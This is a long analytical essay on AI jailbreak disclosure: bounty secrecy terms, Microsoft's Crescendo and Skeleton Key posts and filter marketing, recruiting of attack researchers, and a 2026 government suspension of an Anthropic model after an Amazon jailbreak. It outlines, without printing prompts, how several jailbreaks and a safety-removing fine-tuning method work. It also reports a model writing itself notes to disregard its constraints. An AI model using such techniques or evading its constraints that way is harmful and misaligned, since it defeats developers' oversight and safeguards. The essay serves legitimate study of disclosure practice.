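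Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (2023), Google vice president Royal Hansen cited both Project Zero and the White House commitments when he announced rewards for attacks on generative AI. But Google's later programme for AI flaws leaves out jailbreaks, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported, although the company still encourages people to report them by other means.

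Google says a bounty is the wrong tool because repairing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a filter can stop a known class quickly while the weakness in the model remains. Even if Google is right about repairs, finders may still need a proper channel. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's alternatives, they found a thumbs-down button that brings no acknowledgement and a legal form that doesn't guarantee action. Neither lets finders describe how a jailbreak works.

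Developers do have a good reason for some secrecy, because full details of a jailbreak would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that disclosing a jailbreak before it is fixed could lead to serious harm. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe on this scale, even if what it does stays the same.

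The bounties also cover more dangerous material than a general technique such as many-shot jailbreaking. A company could justify keeping even a fixed jailbreak secret, because it might still work on a competitor's model or help someone devise a variation.

But this defence covers only part of what the agreements forbid. If a jailbreak that one developer has fixed still threatens a competitor, the finder should be free to warn that competitor. Saying in general terms that a universal jailbreak existed and how long it took to fix would help attackers little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Their proposal would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. The agreements' broader terms also protect companies from embarrassment,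 and nobody has offered a comparably good safety reason for them.

They may also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, without notifying anyone. Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports by email, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the case when they say that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak. But an email address comes with no promise about repair or publication.

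### What changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic relaxed its disclosure terms for people who find cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Under its programme for these jailbreaks, finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic already offered nearly the same terms for ordinary security flaws, although the cyber programme pays nothing.

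| Channel | What it covers | Reward | Whether the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | Up to $50,000 | No, the agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
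| Anthropic, public bug bounty | Infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks | Varies | Yes, after agreeing the timing |

The cyber programme shows that a developer can apply coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks, even if it took government pressure to bring that about.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool intended to take the decision away from developers. It sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC, which can contact all the affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearing house. It would notify every affected developer at the same time, allow a limited period for repairs and publish how long each company took.

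Such a clearing house would make free-riding easier to detect, at least for flaws that outsiders find, because its figures would show which companies are slow. It couldn't force a developer to report flaws that its own staff find. FLARE-AI is also at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to respond. Developers that publish jailbreaks to set rules for the industry should welcome it, and whether they sign up will be better evidence of that motive than what they write about responsible disclosure.

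In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment in its own models, meaning behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions. It covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or try to evade oversight. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* reported that OpenAI disclosed six cases at the same time. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints, though nobody outside had tricked it into doing so. The framework is not a policy on jailbreaks by users.

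OpenAI argued for the framework by saying that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". That argument would apply to jailbreaks too. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the framework could encourage other developers to adopt similar practices, but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides which cases to disclose, and outsiders who find jailbreaks through its bio bounty still can't publish them.

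## The case that publication sells safety products

A developer that shares jailbreaks to encourage good disclosure habits may wait years for other companies to do the same, but one that sells protection against jailbreaks can profit much sooner. Microsoft is the main example because it sells filters for the models it hosts on Azure. When it publishes a jailbreak that works on every developer's models, it also describes a problem that its own products are meant to solve.

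### Why a shared weakness creates demand for a filter

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on one developer's model and learns of a jailbreak that works only on that model. The bank can switch to a competitor's model. But if the jailbreak works on every leading model, switching between them doesn't help. The bank can then wait for developers to retrain their models, or buy a filter, such as a safety classifier, that runs outside the model and works with any model the bank uses.

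Suppose a bank expects to lose $100,000 a year from misuse of its present model and would expect to lose $20,000 with the best alternative model. Switching would save $80,000, while a filter that prevents 70% of the present loss would save $70,000, so the bank would rather switch. If the jailbreak works equally well on every model, the expected loss with the alternative rises to $100,000 and switching saves nothing, but the filter still saves $70,000. News of an industry-wide jailbreak therefore helps a filter seller by removing the main alternative to its product.

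Microsoft made the same point in its Skeleton Key post, arguing that a jailbreak can defeat most or all of the guardrails a vendor has trained into a model, which makes protection at other layers "a critical design choice". The advice is sound, and it also gives customers a reason to buy filters.

Microsoft has to be careful with this argument because it also sells the models. VentureBeat noted in 2024 that Microsoft had started with OpenAI's models and added others, including Mistral's. If a jailbreak report frightened customers away from AI altogether, Microsoft would lose far more than it could earn from filters. It does best when customers are worried enough to want protection but still keep buying AI, and a report that presents the problem with a remedy can encourage both. VentureBeat expected Microsoft's emphasis on trustworthy AI to "eventually help rope in more customers".

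### The Crescendo post

Crescendo gradually leads a model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. Microsoft's researchers described it in a paper on 2 April 2024, according to SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Microsoft published its blog post nine days later.

In the first paragraph of that post, Microsoft linked to safety tools it had "recently announced" for Azure customers. The tools, announced two weeks earlier in *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* (28 March 2024), included an expanded version of Prompt Shields, which blocks malicious prompts before they reach a model, and automated tests of how easily an application can be jailbroken. Later in the post, Microsoft named Azure AI Content Safety, the service that includes Prompt Shields, as an example of an "AI Watchdog", its name for a safety classifier trained on examples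 of attacks.

However, much of the post is poor advertising. Microsoft listed five kinds of defence but named a product for only one. It admitted that Crescendo could get past many existing content filters, and that its own standard filtering at first failed to detect the attack because each message looked harmless by itself. A marketing department would be unlikely to disclose this two weeks after announcing a filter, though the admission was easier to make once Microsoft had found a solution.

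Microsoft also made part of that answer public. It reported that running an existing detector, unmodified, on the whole conversation instead of only the latest message made Crescendo much less effective. Any competitor with its own filter could easily copy this.

The publicity still favoured the product. SC Media's headline was about Microsoft's defence, although the news was that Microsoft had found a new attack. Dicker Data, which distributes Microsoft's products to other businesses, reprinted the post on its website. That shows the post was useful to people selling Microsoft's products, whatever its writers intended.

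### The Skeleton Key post

Microsoft published its post on the Skeleton Key jailbreak on 26 June 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. The jailbreak gets a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. Microsoft reported that all seven affected models, none of them its own, complied fully with requests on subjects such as explosives and bioweapons.

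This post is more commercial than the one on Crescendo. Microsoft recommended filtering inputs, filtering outputs, monitoring for abuse and writing better standing instructions for the model, and it named an Azure product or service for each of the first three. A separate section on building with Azure recommended Prompt Shields, Defender for Cloud (which alerts security staff to attacks) and Purview (which helps companies control their data).

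Microsoft may have been selling Azure more than its Prompt Shields filter. It said it turns Prompt Shields on by default for models it hosts as a service in its Azure catalogue, and had already dealt with Skeleton Key in the models it manages. A customer who bought a model directly from its maker could see this as a reason to buy it through Microsoft instead.

DailyAI, a news site, concluded that the Skeleton Key research was "in part, an opportunity to market" Azure's new safety features. The words "in part" are fair, but DailyAI's only evidence of this motive was that the products existed. It also thought Skeleton Key exposed a real weakness, since even such a simple jailbreak worked on advanced models.

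Microsoft did not say how often Prompt Shields stops Skeleton Key, which would have helped buyers decide how far to rely on the product. In April it had given figures for Spotlighting, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails. It said Spotlighting cut the success rate of such attacks from more than 20 per cent to a level too low to detect.

### How the posts fit the product launches

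| Date | Product launch | Jailbreak publication |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Jailbreak filter, later renamed Prompt Shield | |
| 28 March 2024 | New Prompt Shield for indirect attacks, safety evaluations and monitoring | |
| 2 April 2024 | | Crescendo paper |
| 11 April 2024 | | Crescendo post |
| 6 May 2024 | Threat protection for AI in Defender for Cloud (preview) | |
| 26 June 2024 | | Skeleton Key post |
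| 2025 | Spotlighting added to Prompt Shields | |

Microsoft released its jailbreak filter months before it published Crescendo or Skeleton Key, so it did not build the filter in response to either. If Microsoft published these jailbreaks to sell safety products, it must have been using them to promote tools it already had.

The timing of the posts is weak evidence that they were meant to promote security products, because the company launches such products so often. The Crescendo post came two weeks after one launch and the Skeleton Key post about seven weeks after another, but any date between 28 March and the end of June would have fallen within eight weeks of one of these launches.

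The Defender launch suggests that Microsoft did not time its Skeleton Key post to boost sales. In *New capabilities to help you secure your AI transformation* (2024), Microsoft claimed that Defender for Cloud was the first product of its kind to protect AI applications while they run, and it listed jailbreaks first among the threats that would trigger an alert. Redmondmag's *Hardening Gen AI Application Security with Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (2024) covered the launch on 6 May, the week of RSA Conference, a large security trade event where Microsoft was demonstrating its products. A new jailbreak would have been good publicity that week. But Microsoft was still testing Skeleton Key in April and May, and it had to notify the other vendors before publishing. It mentioned the jailbreak briefly at its own Build conference, under the name Master Key, and published the details in late June.

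Few readers could have bought the new protection when the post appeared. Microsoft had launched it as a "limited public preview", and in July 2024 customers still had to fill out a form and wait for Microsoft's decision, according to its *Enable threat protection for AI workloads (preview)*. Microsoft later opened the preview to everyone. Jeffrey Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, wrote that it was free at that stage but that Microsoft planned to charge for the finished service. He added that it also covered models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, which both had models on the Skeleton Key list. A free preview can still lead to later sales, so this is evidence only against the idea that Microsoft wanted quick revenue.

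### Evidence against a sales motive

Microsoft gave its competitors advance notice of both jailbreaks, which it would hardly have done if it mainly wanted to make them look bad. But the notice also fits a sales motive. Microsoft's customers were using some of the vulnerable models through Azure, and publishing an attack on those models before anyone had prepared a defence would have been bad for business.

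PyRIT, the testing tool that Microsoft recommended in both posts, is free, and anyone can inspect its code. Microsoft added Skeleton Key to it, so other companies could check their own systems for the weakness. Giving away a tool that finds weaknesses is a good way to attract customers for a product that protects against them. But customers can also use PyRIT to test Microsoft's filter or to choose a competitor's, so it would be odd for a company interested only in sales to give it away.

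In both posts, Microsoft also said it had updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants to reduce the jailbreak's impact. Someone writing a pure sales pitch would have left this out or presented Copilot as immune. The admission probably did Microsoft little harm, because the company announced the problem and the update together.

More surprisingly, Microsoft praised a defence that no customer could buy as a filter. OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the attack came in a user's message, and Microsoft credited the model's ability to distinguish such messages from the instructions that set up an application. This showed that developers can build useful protection into the model itself, which weakens the case for a separate filter. Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4, so the finding did not hurt its business overall, but a writer who only wanted to promote Prompt Shields would have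 had no reason to include it.

### Microsoft's later reports

A Microsoft report from February 2026 departs from the pattern of the Skeleton Key post, which is evidence against selling filters being the company's main reason for publishing. Microsoft (2026) reported that a training method normally used to make models better behaved could also remove their safety training, and that a single, fairly mild example was enough. The method worked on 15 language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. It changes the model itself, whereas the 2024 jailbreaks changed only the conversation.

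Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *GRP-Obliteration*, the research behind the post, that their method removed safeguards more thoroughly on average than the best existing techniques, while leaving the models largely as useful as before. Mark Russinovich is the chief technology officer of Azure, so the finding came from a part of Microsoft connected to selling cloud services.

Yet the post recommends no Azure product. Its only commercial content is the general invitation to learn about Microsoft's security products that appears at the end of posts on the company's security blog. Microsoft also avoided exaggerating the danger, saying that it was not calling today's safety training ineffective and that this training often reduces harmful output in practice.

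One explanation is that Microsoft had less to sell. All 15 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a criminal who has retrained a downloaded model will not install a filter. But Microsoft also advised honest customers who adapt such models to run safety evaluations alongside their usual tests, and it has sold tools for this since 2024. If it had been eager to promote Azure, it would have linked to those tools, but it did not.

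Microsoft told The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that it chose open models because the researchers needed access to the models' inner workings. That is a good technical reason, but it does not explain why Microsoft left out Phi, its own family of open-weight models. The post is less commercial than the Skeleton Key post but not more considerate towards competitors, since, unlike the 2024 posts, it does not mention any advance notice to the models' makers.

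Another later Microsoft report described how companies hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make AI assistants favour their products. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies target other people's assistants and aren't trying to extract forbidden answers, so these prompts are not jailbreaks. Here too, though, Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot and was continuing to do so. Readers who use Copilot need to know this, and it also reflects well on the product.

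Other Microsoft publications openly promote its products. Vanessa Ho, in a feature for Microsoft's news site, introduced jailbreaks and then presented Microsoft's guardrails and security tools as the protection against them. Microsoft published *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* after its 2025 Build conference. In it, the company told corporate technology buyers that adopting Prompt Shields was "a strategic imperative", quoted a satisfied customer, the Korean company Wrtn, and described how the insurer AXA uses its filters.

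That sales article shows how research can help sell a product even when the original report contains no advertising. In it, Microsoft called itself a leader in identifying and mitigating attacks on AI models, referred to decades of research, and promoted Spotlighting as a new feature of Prompt Shields. Microsoft had described the technique a year earlier in the Crescendo post, where competitors could read about it and build their own versions. A company that cared about sharing research as well as sales could reasonably publish first and sell later, but one that cared only about sales would have kept the idea secret until the product was ready.

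### Firms whose only business is security

Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has a simpler commercial interest than Microsoft, because each jailbreak it publishes demonstrates the service it sells.

In July 2026 Mindgard found jailbreaks in two versions of Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The findings became public in September. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and volunteered further ideas. Mindgard warned that hackers might use one of them, Kimi K2.6, to run code on the computers connected to it and launch attacks from there. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings internally, was talking with Mindgard, and welcomed outside testing.

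Mindgard did not establish whether the models' information about weapons or assassinations would work. This matters because a model that gives useless instructions has failed to refuse but has not helped anyone build a weapon. The demonstration was alarming enough to attract news coverage without such testing, so a firm seeking publicity had little reason to do it. Testing the instructions would also be difficult and potentially dangerous, which would deter even a firm that was not seeking publicity.

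Government testers, who do not sell safety filters, had already found problems with the newer Kimi model, K3. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that a joint British and American assessment on 23 July found that K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from assisting with cyberattacks. The assessment also measured the model's skill. NIST, the American standards agency, described one test that used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

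The governments tested cyberattacks and Mindgard reported on weapons and assassinations, so their results do not directly confirm each other. But the governments' results make Mindgard's general claim, that Kimi's safeguards were weak, more believable. The American government also has reasons to find fault with a leading Chinese model, but they differ from Mindgard's. When testers with different interests find similar weaknesses, one tester's sales motive is a poor reason to dismiss the finding.

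Mindgard says that in February 2024 it found two weaknesses in Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, and reported them to the company. One let attackers evade Prompt Shield, the part of the service meant to stop jailbreaks. Mindgard announced the weaknesses that October and credited its own automated testing platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters* (2024). The announcement therefore advertised a product, as Microsoft's posts had.

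If Mindgard's dates are right, it reported the weaknesses before Microsoft recommended Azure AI Content Safety in the Crescendo post and Prompt Shields in the Skeleton Key post. Microsoft mentioned neither weakness in those posts. It may have fixed them by then, and even a filter with known weaknesses can stop most attacks, so the recommendations were not necessarily misleading. But knowing about the weaknesses would have helped readers decide how much to trust the filters.

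### Anthropic's different incentive

A jailbreak that works on every company's models can bring Microsoft customers for its filters, but it does not do the same for Anthropic unless Anthropic sells its safety classifiers for use with other companies' models. Anthropic profits from the bank only if the bank switches to Claude. It therefore wants customers to believe that some models resist jailbreaks better than others, while a company that sells filters does better when all models seem equally weak.

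By this reasoning, Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking post was bad for business. Customers learned from it that Claude shared a weakness with its competitors, and other companies could copy the defence that had worked best. A test in which Claude did better than its competitors would help Anthropic's sales staff much more. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is an example, though FAR.AI, not Anthropic, published that result.

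Any reputation Anthropic gains by admitting the flaw is harder to measure than filter sales, and harder to trace to one publication.

### How much a product link proves

A company that finds a jailbreak and sells a working defence will usually mention the defence, whether it wants to warn people or make money. Leaving it out of a sincere warning would be strange, since readers want to know how to protect themselves.

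As an invented example, suppose that 95 per cent of jailbreak reports written mainly to sell something mention the publisher's product, and so do 80 per cent of sincere warnings from companies that have one. A reader who initially thinks the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of a sales motive only from 50 to about 54 per cent on seeing a product mentioned. If the company doesn't mention a product that would have suited the report, the probability falls to 20 per cent. Leaving out a product is therefore much stronger evidence about motive than mentioning one, provided that the company had a suitable product to sell.

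Microsoft could have promoted its safety evaluations in the February 2026 post but didn't. This suggests that Microsoft will publish research on broken safeguards without promoting a product. The post is weaker evidence about its motives in 2024, when the tools were new and Microsoft had more reason to advertise them.

How a company writes about its product reveals more about its sales motive than whether it mentions the product. In the Crescendo post, Microsoft mostly described its defences in terms that any company could use. In the Skeleton Key post, it attached its own brand to three of the four defences and added an overview of Azure's security products. The sales motive probably shaped what Microsoft wrote about Skeleton Key, but there is little evidence that it meets the test for a decisive motive, since Microsoft would probably have published the jailbreak without it.

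## The case that publication attracts researchers

Publishing jailbreaks may help Anthropic hire researchers. People who study attacks on AI models build their careers on published work, which shows other employers what they can do and brings invitations to collaborate. A company that keeps its findings secret asks them to give up these benefits. If enough of them refuse, or want much higher pay, the company may do better to let them publish, even when a paper embarrasses it or helps a competitor.

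### What researchers give up in order to publish

Comparing salaries at firms that allow publishing with salaries at firms that don't can give the wrong value for this freedom, because open firms may attract better researchers, who would earn more anywhere. Suppose one biologist has offers of $100,000 from a secretive firm and $90,000 from an open one, while a more sought-after biologist has offers of $140,000 and $125,000. Both would earn less at the open firm. But if the first takes the secretive job and the second takes the open one, open firms will appear to pay $25,000 more.

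Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by studying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and comparing each person's offers. Firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own research offered them less money. He estimated the discount at about 25 per cent in a 1999 working paper. The discount remained when he excluded university offers, but it appeared only when he compared offers to the same person.

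Stern might have found the opposite, because scientists who publish can learn of outside discoveries earlier, which makes them more valuable to a firm, and the firm might share the profits with them. In his data, the biologists' taste for science outweighed this effect. However, his measure combines the freedom to publish with the freedom to choose research topics, and the biologists may have cared more about choosing their topics.

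*The Price of Silence* draws on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. The extra pay they wanted for accepting restrictions varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. More capable and better-trained scientists tended to want more. Those who valued publishing mainly for its help in the job market wanted less than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge, perhaps because money makes up for a lost career benefit more easily than for a lost chance to contribute to science. If AI researchers are similar, a developer that forbids publishing will tend to lose its most capable staff and those who most want to share what they find.

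Recruiting is a common explanation for why companies publish research. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and found that 33.5 per cent discussed attracting and keeping researchers as an incentive. Only access to outside knowledge came up more often, in 35.4 per cent, while 26.8 per cent discussed the firm's reputation. These percentages count studies, so they don't measure how strongly each incentive affects companies. The review also describes a snowball effect, in which a firm that lets its staff publish can hire a highly regarded scientist, who then attracts others.

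Much of this research concerns drug, biotechnology and chemical firms. A drug company can often patent a molecule before publishing its findings, but no patent will stop criminals from using a jailbreak. An AI developer therefore has more to lose from publishing.

### Why the argument extends to jailbreaks

Researchers who specialise in attacks want to publish jailbreaks because those are their results. A developer could satisfy other researchers by letting them publish harmless work while keeping its jailbreaks secret. The recruiting argument therefore applies mainly to attack specialists, a small group that developers need in order to find flaws before criminals do.

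Those who think developers publish jailbreaks to attract researchers say this motive explains why Anthropic published the full method of many-shot jailbreaking, which the wish to warn others and the hope of reciprocity don't account for. Researchers get little public credit for a confidential briefing, and a leading conference would probably reject a paper that left out how the attack worked.

The savings on wages may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer employs 20 such specialists and each would want an extra $100,000 a year to work in secret. Letting them publish saves $2 million a year, which is worthwhile if the papers cost the company less than that through misuse, embarrassment and help to competitors. A leading developer could easily pay the $2 million, so saving on wages is probably a weaker reason to publish jailbreaks than the risk of losing someone whom no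 salary would keep.

### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

Nicholas Carlini may be one researcher who was attracted by the freedom to publish. In March 2025 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he left because he disagreed with Google DeepMind's leadership about publishing. He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not contain publicity or lawyers' hedging.

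He wrote that the leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and kept the details of his complaints private.

Before choosing Anthropic, he spent more than 20 hours talking to its staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers. As far as he could tell, they agreed with him about publishing security research. Anthropic would keep its work on training the best models and designing products private but publish safety research, because nobody yet knows how to make models safe and safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage.

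This is good evidence that publication rules affect where researchers work. But Carlini did not mention publishing when he listed his reasons for choosing Anthropic. His most important reason was that he could influence the design of leading models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could easily leave if the job went badly. He had considered starting a security nonprofit or, less seriously, applying for a university post, and he could presumably have published freely in either role. He seems to have required freedom to publish from any employer, then chosen among those that offered it for other reasons.

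Carlini also had not started the job, so he knew Anthropic's attitude from conversations with people who presumably wanted to hire him. He warned readers never to trust a company completely. Google DeepMind's leaders might describe the disagreement differently.

One researcher's account, even if accurate, could not establish Anthropic's motive. Carlini would have found the policy equally attractive whether Anthropic had adopted it only to warn other developers or only to hire people like him.

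Carlini admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. This points towards hiring as a motive, because a company that wanted to warn the field would have reason to let all its safety researchers publish, not only the prominent ones who would otherwise work elsewhere. But he did not say what the assurances were or how they differed from the usual terms, so the exception may have been small.

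Anthropic did let Carlini publish. Less than six months after his announcement, he and seven co-authors published Anthropic's report on its tests of OpenAI's models.

### Job notices, challenges and fellowships

If developers use jailbreak reports to recruit, one might expect some of the reports to advertise jobs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the company's system of safety classifiers, ends with a notice headed "Join our team" that invites applications from people who want to work on jailbreak robustness and related problems. Anthropic's follow-up, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, has no such notice, and neither do the three best-known posts of 2024.

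| Report | Date | Main subject | Job notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | Attack | No |
| Microsoft, Crescendo | April 2024 | Attack and defences | No |
| Microsoft, Skeleton Key | June 2024 | Attack and defences | No |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers | February 2025 | Defence | Yes |
| Anthropic, next-generation classifiers | January 2026 | Defence | No |

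The last two reports are mainly about a defence, though both also describe jailbreaks that got past it. The only notice therefore appeared in a report where Anthropic's safeguards did fairly well, rather than in one that announced a new attack.

A hiring notice in one of five reports is little sign of recruiting, but five reports from two companies are too few to show a general pattern. The lack of a notice also proves little, because a specialist who admires a paper can easily find the vacancies. Anthropic advertises plenty of them. One advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness*, lists jailbreak robustness among the team's projects. In a forum post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the company's Safeguards team told potential applicants that it builds constitutional classifiers. Readers of the published research would already have had a good idea of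 the work.

The timing also fits recruiting as a motive. Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team "following the release of Constitutional Classifiers" and said that it was hiring. Mrinank Sharma, who co-wrote Anthropic's many-shot paper, led the new team, so the company had kept at least one researcher who had published an attack. But a company that has just finished a successful project often has both results to publish and more work to do, so Anthropic might have published and hired at the same time for separate reasons.

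Anthropic also found people who could break its safeguards. For a week in February 2025, it invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by its classifiers. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 passed at least one of the eight levels, and four passed them all. Anthropic paid these four a total of $55,000 and published their names, which would be useful to an employer looking for skilled attackers.

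The challenge also had a clear safety purpose. In an earlier private test, 183 active participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, and the public challenge produced one. Anthropic thanked the winners by name, which made it easy for competitors to approach them, and did not mention offering any of them a job. Anthropic's closed bounty for biological threats gives the company more of a recruiting advantage, because participants can't show other employers the jailbreaks they found.

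Fellowships and joint papers let a company get to know researchers before hiring them. Anthropic's *Join our team* page lists fellowships in AI safety and AI security, and the Safeguards Research Team said it would also run projects through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. The many-shot paper had authors from Anthropic and from universities including Toronto, Stanford and Harvard. These arrangements can lead to jobs, but they also give a company extra help with its research, so evidence that it had hired fellows, outside authors or challenge winners would point more directly to recruiting.

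### Whose motive counts

In Carlini's view, what matters is what the people in a company want and what its processes make easy or hard, since "a company doesn't want anything". Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak and wants to warn other developers. Her manager cares little about the warning but approves the paper because she would resign if he refused. Neither her wish to warn developers nor his wish to keep her would have been enough alone to get the paper published.

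The researcher wanted to warn people and may have written every word of the report sincerely, but management might not have published it if nobody had threatened to leave. Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing its many-shot jailbreaking work, and recruiting isn't among them. Those reasons could be an honest account of what the researchers wanted and still leave out why their managers agreed.

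However, a recruiting motive need not make the warnings less sincere. If the findings of *The Price of Silence* carry over to AI, freedom to publish matters most to researchers who want to advance knowledge. A company that allows publishing for selfish reasons will then tend to attract researchers who want to warn others. It will also risk losing them if it later tries to silence them. That risk is smaller if other developers restrict publishing too, though researchers could still move to nonprofits and universities.

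The two motives would lead a company to publish different things. Specialists admire new and clever attacks, so a developer that publishes mainly to recruit has little reason to report that an old attack still works on its latest model, even if its customers badly need to know. The exchange of tests between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 was closer to this less glamorous work. A new technique would probably have brought the researchers more credit, so recruiting explains the exchange less well than the many-shot paper.

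## The case that publication influences governments

Governments buy AI models, write the rules for them and can force a company to withdraw one, so developers have reason to care what officials think of their jailbreak reports. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers named public policy as a fallback aim of their work on many-shot jailbreaking.

### How a report could help a developer with officials

Publishing jailbreaks may earn a developer a reputation for candour. Officials have more reason to believe a developer's assurances about a new model if it has admitted flaws in earlier ones. This reputation takes time to build, so a developer that wants it should publish early, when no decision about the company is pending, and should include flaws that embarrass it. It would probably also tell officials before the public, because officials dislike learning of dangers from the news.

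A jailbreak report can also support rules that the developer already meets. If a new law required safety classifiers on every advanced model, a company that already ran them would pay little extra, while competitors without them would have to build them. A developer seeking such a law would publish while officials were drafting rules, address lawmakers and standards bodies, and recommend measures that resembled its own practice.

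A report can also make a competitor look unsafe, most effectively just after the competitor launches a model or just before a government chooses a supplier. The developer's own model would do better in the comparison or be left out of it. A private warning to the government may work better than publication for this purpose, because the competitor can't answer a report it hasn't seen.

The 2024 reports gave other companies advance notice, which is more consistent with a wish to seem candid than with a wish to hurt competitors. The jailbreak report with the greatest political effect came two years later and was not published.

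### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration in the spring of 2026. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after it rejected contract terms that allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic had cited concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and was fighting the label in court.

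The two sides still worked together on AI security. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, whose provisions include a clearinghouse where government agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials on the approach behind the order.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected.

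In the document it published with Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. This account comes from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Researchers at Amazon then got past one safeguard by asking the model to fix some code. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon shared a report on this with administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' sources, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

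On Friday afternoon Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. The order relied on export controls, which treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Nolan noted that the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

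The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

In its launch document, Anthropic disclosed a jailbreak that a British government body had found. That candour didn't protect the company from the American government, which acted on a different jailbreak three days later.

### Why Amazon might have warned the government

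Amazon gave its report to officials but did not publish it. Anthropic also got a copy, though Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon had tested Fable 5.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and trains competing models. Sabotage is a weak explanation for Amazon's report to officials, because the suspension cost Amazon sales and threatened the value of its investment. The timing does fit an attempt to make a competitor look unsafe, since the report came two days after Anthropic's launch.

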